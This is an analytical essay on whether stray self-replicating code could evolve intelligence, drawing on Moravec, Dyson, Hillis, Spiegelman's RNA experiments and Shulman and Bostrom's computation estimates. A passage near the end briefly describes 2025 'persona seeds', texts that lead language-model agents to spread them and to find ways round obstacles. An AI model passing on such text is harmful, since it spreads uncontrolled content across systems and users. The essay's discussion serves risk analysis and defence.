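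Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) compares robots with animals stage by stage. A light-seeking robot of about 1950 was roughly as capable as a bacterium, a camera-guided cart of 1980 resembled a slug, and the robots of 2000 had about the computing power of a guppy. Moravec also calculated that the memory of large computers grew as much in a decade as the largest nervous systems had grown in 100 million years, though he admitted that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary. The comparison makes it plausible that many small, useful steps can lead to a mind, but a bigger difficulty is that engineers chose each step when they built the memory and wrote the robots' programs.

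Replicators in a network travel constantly, but Moravec's argument about mobility depends on travellers meeting something new. The ARPANET's faulty updates reached almost every node, but the nodes all ran the same program. In Network Tierra, where the machines did differ, selection kept the sensory parts that replicators used to choose between them, which mildly supports his argument.

Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997), a review of George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* with an interview, describes his view that fragments of software replicate across the internet much as DNA replicates in cells, and that a new intelligence could emerge from them. Dyson held that all intelligence is collective, including that of a brain's billions of neurons. He also thought that complex things arise most easily when simpler ones join. In his example, chance is more likely to produce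 a book by combining words into sentences, and sentences into paragraphs, than by shuffling letters.

The obvious objection is that people design and copy software. Dyson replied that software corresponds to DNA rather than to a whole organism, and DNA also needs a host to copy it. That is a good answer about copying, but it doesn't address selection. People mostly keep programs that are useful to them, so the growing sophistication of software reflects what people want and what programmers can write. Dyson also counted people as part of the new intelligence, and told Salon that the internet "wouldn't function for a minute" without them. But a collective that includes millions of people is already intelligent, so its achievements don't show that the code could think.

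The most quoted remark on the subject comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. One was that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up". People who repeat the remark often omit the users. When Vinge returned to networks later in the essay, he discussed tools that would make groups of people cleverer together, and gave the "group mind" of the discussion system Usenet as an early example. He offered no mechanism by which replicating code would become intelligent.

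### What emergence leaves out

Danny Hillis examined the hope behind such predictions in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden*, and considered it unlikely that a random network of artificial neurons would become intelligent. The hope is that intelligence emerges from neurons as snowflakes emerge from water molecules, so someone could connect enough artificial neurons and wait for them to start thinking. Hillis called this idea seductive because it would let people build a mind without understanding one.

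He did think that people could produce some complex behaviour without fully understanding it. For example, the equations for a fluid flowing past a barrier are too hard to solve except in simple cases, but a computer can generate realistic whirlpools from imaginary particles that all move at one speed on a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. The particles are nothing like water molecules, but it is enough that their collisions conserve energy and the number of particles. However, the physicists who built the model knew a lot about fluids, which helped them decide which features to keep.

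Hillis also evolved a population of hundreds of thousands of programs that sorted numbers. After tens of thousands of generations, they sorted very efficiently, and he did not understand in detail how they worked. This removes one objection to the last premise, since evolution can evidently produce a skill that nobody understands. But Hillis had made each program's chance of survival depend on how well it sorted, much as Avida rewarded logical operations, and a wild population would have no such reward.

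Emergence can explain how mindless parts could make up a mind, and why even its builder might not understand it, but not why the parts would end up in one of the rare arrangements that think.

Hillis suggested one way this could happen, in what he called a story rather than a theory. Some apes imitated each other's calls, and the catchiest sequences, which he called songs, spread from ape to ape. At first the songs were parasites. Then some became associated with particular situations, such as finding food, and apes that paid attention to them learned something useful. After that, selection favored apes with better memories and songs that were more informative. In the story, human intelligence is the resulting partnership between apes and songs. The songs did not have to become intelligent themselves, because they spread through animals that could already learn, and selection improved those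 animals too.

Hillis guessed that a person's acquired knowledge would fit into about a billion bits, give or take a factor of 100. Ray knew of no digital organism that had evolved more than several thousand bits of genetic information. The rest would have to evolve through selection, unless a program could absorb existing knowledge. Hillis expected people to "inoculate" an artificial mind with human knowledge, as a brewer adds yeast to barley and hops. Training a language model on human writing is fairly close to what he had in mind.

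### Shorter and faster, or more complex

Replicators often do better by losing parts. The classic demonstration used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and has genes made of RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put the virus's RNA into a test tube with chemical building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. They gradually shortened the wait to five minutes, so that the molecules that finished copying first supplied most of the next generation.

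In a cell, the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the tube it needed neither, because the experimenters supplied the enzyme and there was nothing to infect. The RNA lost the ability to produce viruses after the fourth transfer, and by the 74th it had lost 83 percent of its length. The enzyme now made 2.6 times as much RNA per minute. Since each molecule was only 17 percent as long as the original, the number of new copies rose about 15-fold. So brevity was not the only improvement, and Mills and colleagues suggested that the new molecule also worked better with the enzyme. (Retellings often give its length as 218 letters, but that figure belongs to a different molecule, which Kacian, Mills and colleagues (1972), in *A Replicating RNA Molecule Suitable for a Detailed Analysis of Extracellular Evolution*, isolated five years later.)

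Stray code, much like RNA in a tube, would rely on host machinery to copy it, so almost anything it contained beyond what gets it copied would slow it down. Tierra's 22-instruction program evolved under similar pressure. Smaller replicators can also have the advantage without enzymes. Sciworthy describes ring-shaped molecules that copy themselves without any, and rings of three have the advantage over rings of six because they are easier to make.

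Defenders can reply that the result depends on the conditions. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, made one of RNA's four building blocks scarce. Under this scarcity, a strain that had evolved with plenty of all four doubled every 1.81 minutes, while one that had evolved through 40 transfers with the scarcity doubled every 1.16 minutes. The second strain also coped better with a shortage of any of the other three. In another test, they added a chemical that interferes with copying and obtained a strain that doubled about twice as fast as its parent strain when the chemical was present. Selection had produced new abilities, but the molecules' length hardly changed.

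From the experiments, Spiegelman drew the bolder conclusion that selection could have made molecules longer and more complex long before there were cells, according to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*. That may be right, but the 1969 molecules became tougher without becoming longer.

Moravec gave a more general reply in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. He granted that new designs are as likely to be simpler as more complex, but argued that competitors already crowd the simple end of the range, while the complex end is open. A slightly more complex design sometimes succeeds there and raises the upper limit of complexity.

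Whether this works depends on how much of a disadvantage complexity is. Suppose that programs become one level more or less complex at each step, and cannot fall below some minimum. If both directions are equally likely, a typical program will be around 1,000 levels above the minimum after a million steps, and the highest level reached will keep rising. Now suppose that longer programs copy more slowly, so that only 40 percent of steps lead upwards. Eventually, each level will have two thirds as many programs as the one below it. The most complex of a million programs will then be only about 34 levels above the minimum, and more time will hardly raise that number. Tierra looked much more like the second case, except while parasites made extra abilities useful.

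Intelligence takes more resources than most kinds of complexity. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a better brain uses more energy and often takes longer to mature, and that an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. A program that defenders might delete within days also has little time to benefit. But a program can copy what it has learned directly into its offspring, which an animal cannot do through its genes. A short life is therefore less of a handicap for a program, though copying the learned material still takes time.

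### How much searching evolution did

Even if selection can reach intelligence, it may need an enormous number of trials. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They counted neurons instead of animals because testing each brain would require simulating it.

| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Insects alive at one time | 10^19 |
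| Neurons in each, as in a fruit fly | 10^5 |
| Total, with ten times as many to allow for other animals | 10^25 neurons |
| Period to repeat | a billion years |
| Time allowed for the simulation | one year |
| Operations per second to simulate one neuron | about 1 to 10^10, depending on the detail |

They put the requirement at between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. (Multiplying the figures in the table gives a lower end of about 10^34, but the difference does not affect the conclusion.) The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10^16, and they judged that another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a billion of them would still be ten million times too slow to reach even the lower published figure.

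An engineer could avoid much of this work. Natural selection was not directed toward intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the endless contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been fatal also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could cut the requirement by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but they found no good basis for choosing among these figures.

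These savings are available only to someone who directs the search. Nobody would give stray code graded intelligence tests or rescue it from dead ends. On the other hand, a program doesn't have to imitate neurons, and a real network would provide an environment that nobody has to simulate. Stray code might therefore need less searching than the estimate, which measures how much searching preceded the one known success.

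### Why our own existence proves little

Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan on the only planet where we have been able to look, but Shulman and Bostrom explain that intelligence could still be extraordinarily difficult to evolve. Whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who evolves far enough to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. This is an observation selection effect, because only those on planets where intelligence evolved can make the observation.

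Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Every member of that group would observe that evolution had produced intelligence, whether that was easy or hard, so your existence favours neither possibility. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours theories that imply more observers. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely before, this makes easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

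Evidence from other animals avoids most of the problem, because our existence required intelligence to evolve only once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Both lines have since evolved complex learning, memory and tool use, as have crows and elephants. These abilities therefore probably do not need extraordinary luck to evolve from a starting point like that creature.

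All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, a starting point that a stray replicator would lack. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems appeared only once on Earth, so they could have required any amount of luck. The step from an elephant's abilities to ours also happened only once, although humans may have prevented a repetition by occupying the niche. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be exceptionally hard to evolve, but that the evidence rules out many of the possible reasons. For stray code, the evidence is encouraging only about the steps between having a nervous system and having abilities like an elephant's.

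### How capable AI did arise

People eventually made capable AI by training it. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, usually billions, and a way to measure its error. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. After each batch of examples, an algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each number would raise or lower the error, then adjusts all the numbers at once to reduce it. Developers then train the model further on people's preferences and on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

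A round of natural selection provides much less information than a step of AI training, because it shows only which variants left more copies, not which part of a variant was responsible. AI training also began with a vast store of human knowledge. By late 2026 the best AI models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

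Moravec was right that people would do this deliberately and with far less searching than evolution needed, though not quite by the robot-building route he had expected.

People have also used evolution to pursue goals they chose. Dyson describes how Barricelli, after his experiments with numbers in a row, made his organisms' reproduction depend on how well they played Tac-Tix, a simple board game. Barricelli calculated that they might need 10,000 generations to play better than a person in their first few games. In 1963, on a large computer in Manchester, they briefly reached that standard but improved no further. Barricelli attributed this to limited computing time and a limit on the number of instructions each organism could use.

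AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works much better because a language model proposes the changes:

1. People supply a program and another program that scores it.
2. The model reads some of the best versions so far and writes a modified one.
3. The system runs the new version, scores it and adds it to a database.
4. The process repeats, with high-scoring versions more likely to serve as models for later ones.

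AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than by repeatedly applying a method from 1969. It also sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, the same family of models that proposed the changes it tried. Later systems, such as Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, were designed to get good results from far fewer trials.

AlphaEvolve's programs evolve in a real sense, since they vary, pass on their features and survive according to their scores. But they do not copy themselves, and only the score people chose counts. As in the Core War experiments, the model's suggestions are also far from random. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that evolving programs can solve difficult problems, but almost no evidence that they would do so without anyone scoring them.

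### What this means for risk

A replicator doesn't have to be intelligent to do great harm. The three updates that disabled the ARPANET contained no instructions, and the RNA of Qβ, which can take over a bacterium, is only a few thousand letters long. The harm a replicator does depends less on its intelligence than on what else needs the host machinery and how quickly people can respond.

Selection for brevity can make this worse. The shortened RNA in Spiegelman's experiments could no longer produce a virus, but it attached very readily to the copying enzyme. Levisohn and Spiegelman reported that such molecules could compete with the full viral RNA for the enzyme and halt virus production. They hoped to use the molecules as a treatment. In a computer network, the copying machinery would be doing work people wanted done, as the ARPANET's nodes were in 1980.

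A replicator may also use the intelligence of the system that runs it, as Hillis's songs used the apes' intelligence. The persona seeds of 2025 did this in a small way. A short text that leads a language-model agent to pass it on does not have to include a plan for getting round an obstacle if the agent can devise one. Its reach would grow each time developers released a more capable model, even if the text itself never changed. This seems a more realistic worry than code that evolves its own mind, because it does not depend on the last premise. But a capable host can also recognise what a text is doing and refuse to spread it, which no ARPANET node could do.

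A replicator that arose by accident would also be harder to investigate, because there would be no author to question and no original source code to study. When investigators find a program that steals passwords, they can work out what its author wants and guess where it will go next. An accidental replicator would serve no such purpose, and some of its most damaging effects might do nothing to help it spread.

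No one would be expecting it, either. Vinge thought the arrival of superhuman intelligence would probably surprise even the researchers involved, although he was imagining people adjusting a model in a laboratory. Moravec (1993) wrote in *The Age of Robots* that accidents or "unintended interactions" might occasionally produce a rogue robot or corporation with superhuman intelligence. He also expected parasites to evolve in space from parts of larger machines. This is perhaps the closest he came to the stray-code idea, but he was describing a future already full of superhuman minds. For rogues on Earth, he proposed laws requiring other automated companies to deny them services, a remedy that would also suit any replicator that depends on host machinery.

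The lack of an author would also help the defenders. A person who releases a worm can study the defenders' response and send out an improved version, while a stray replicator could improve only through its own variation, and the ARPANET ring had almost none.

The hardest part would be noticing a new replicator early, because scanners mostly look for known programs. Limits on copying don't depend on recognizing the program. If every ARPANET update had included a counter that each node lowered by one before passing the update on, and nodes had discarded updates whose counter reached zero, the ring of 1980 would have died out regardless of its sequence numbers, unless a fault had damaged the counter as well.
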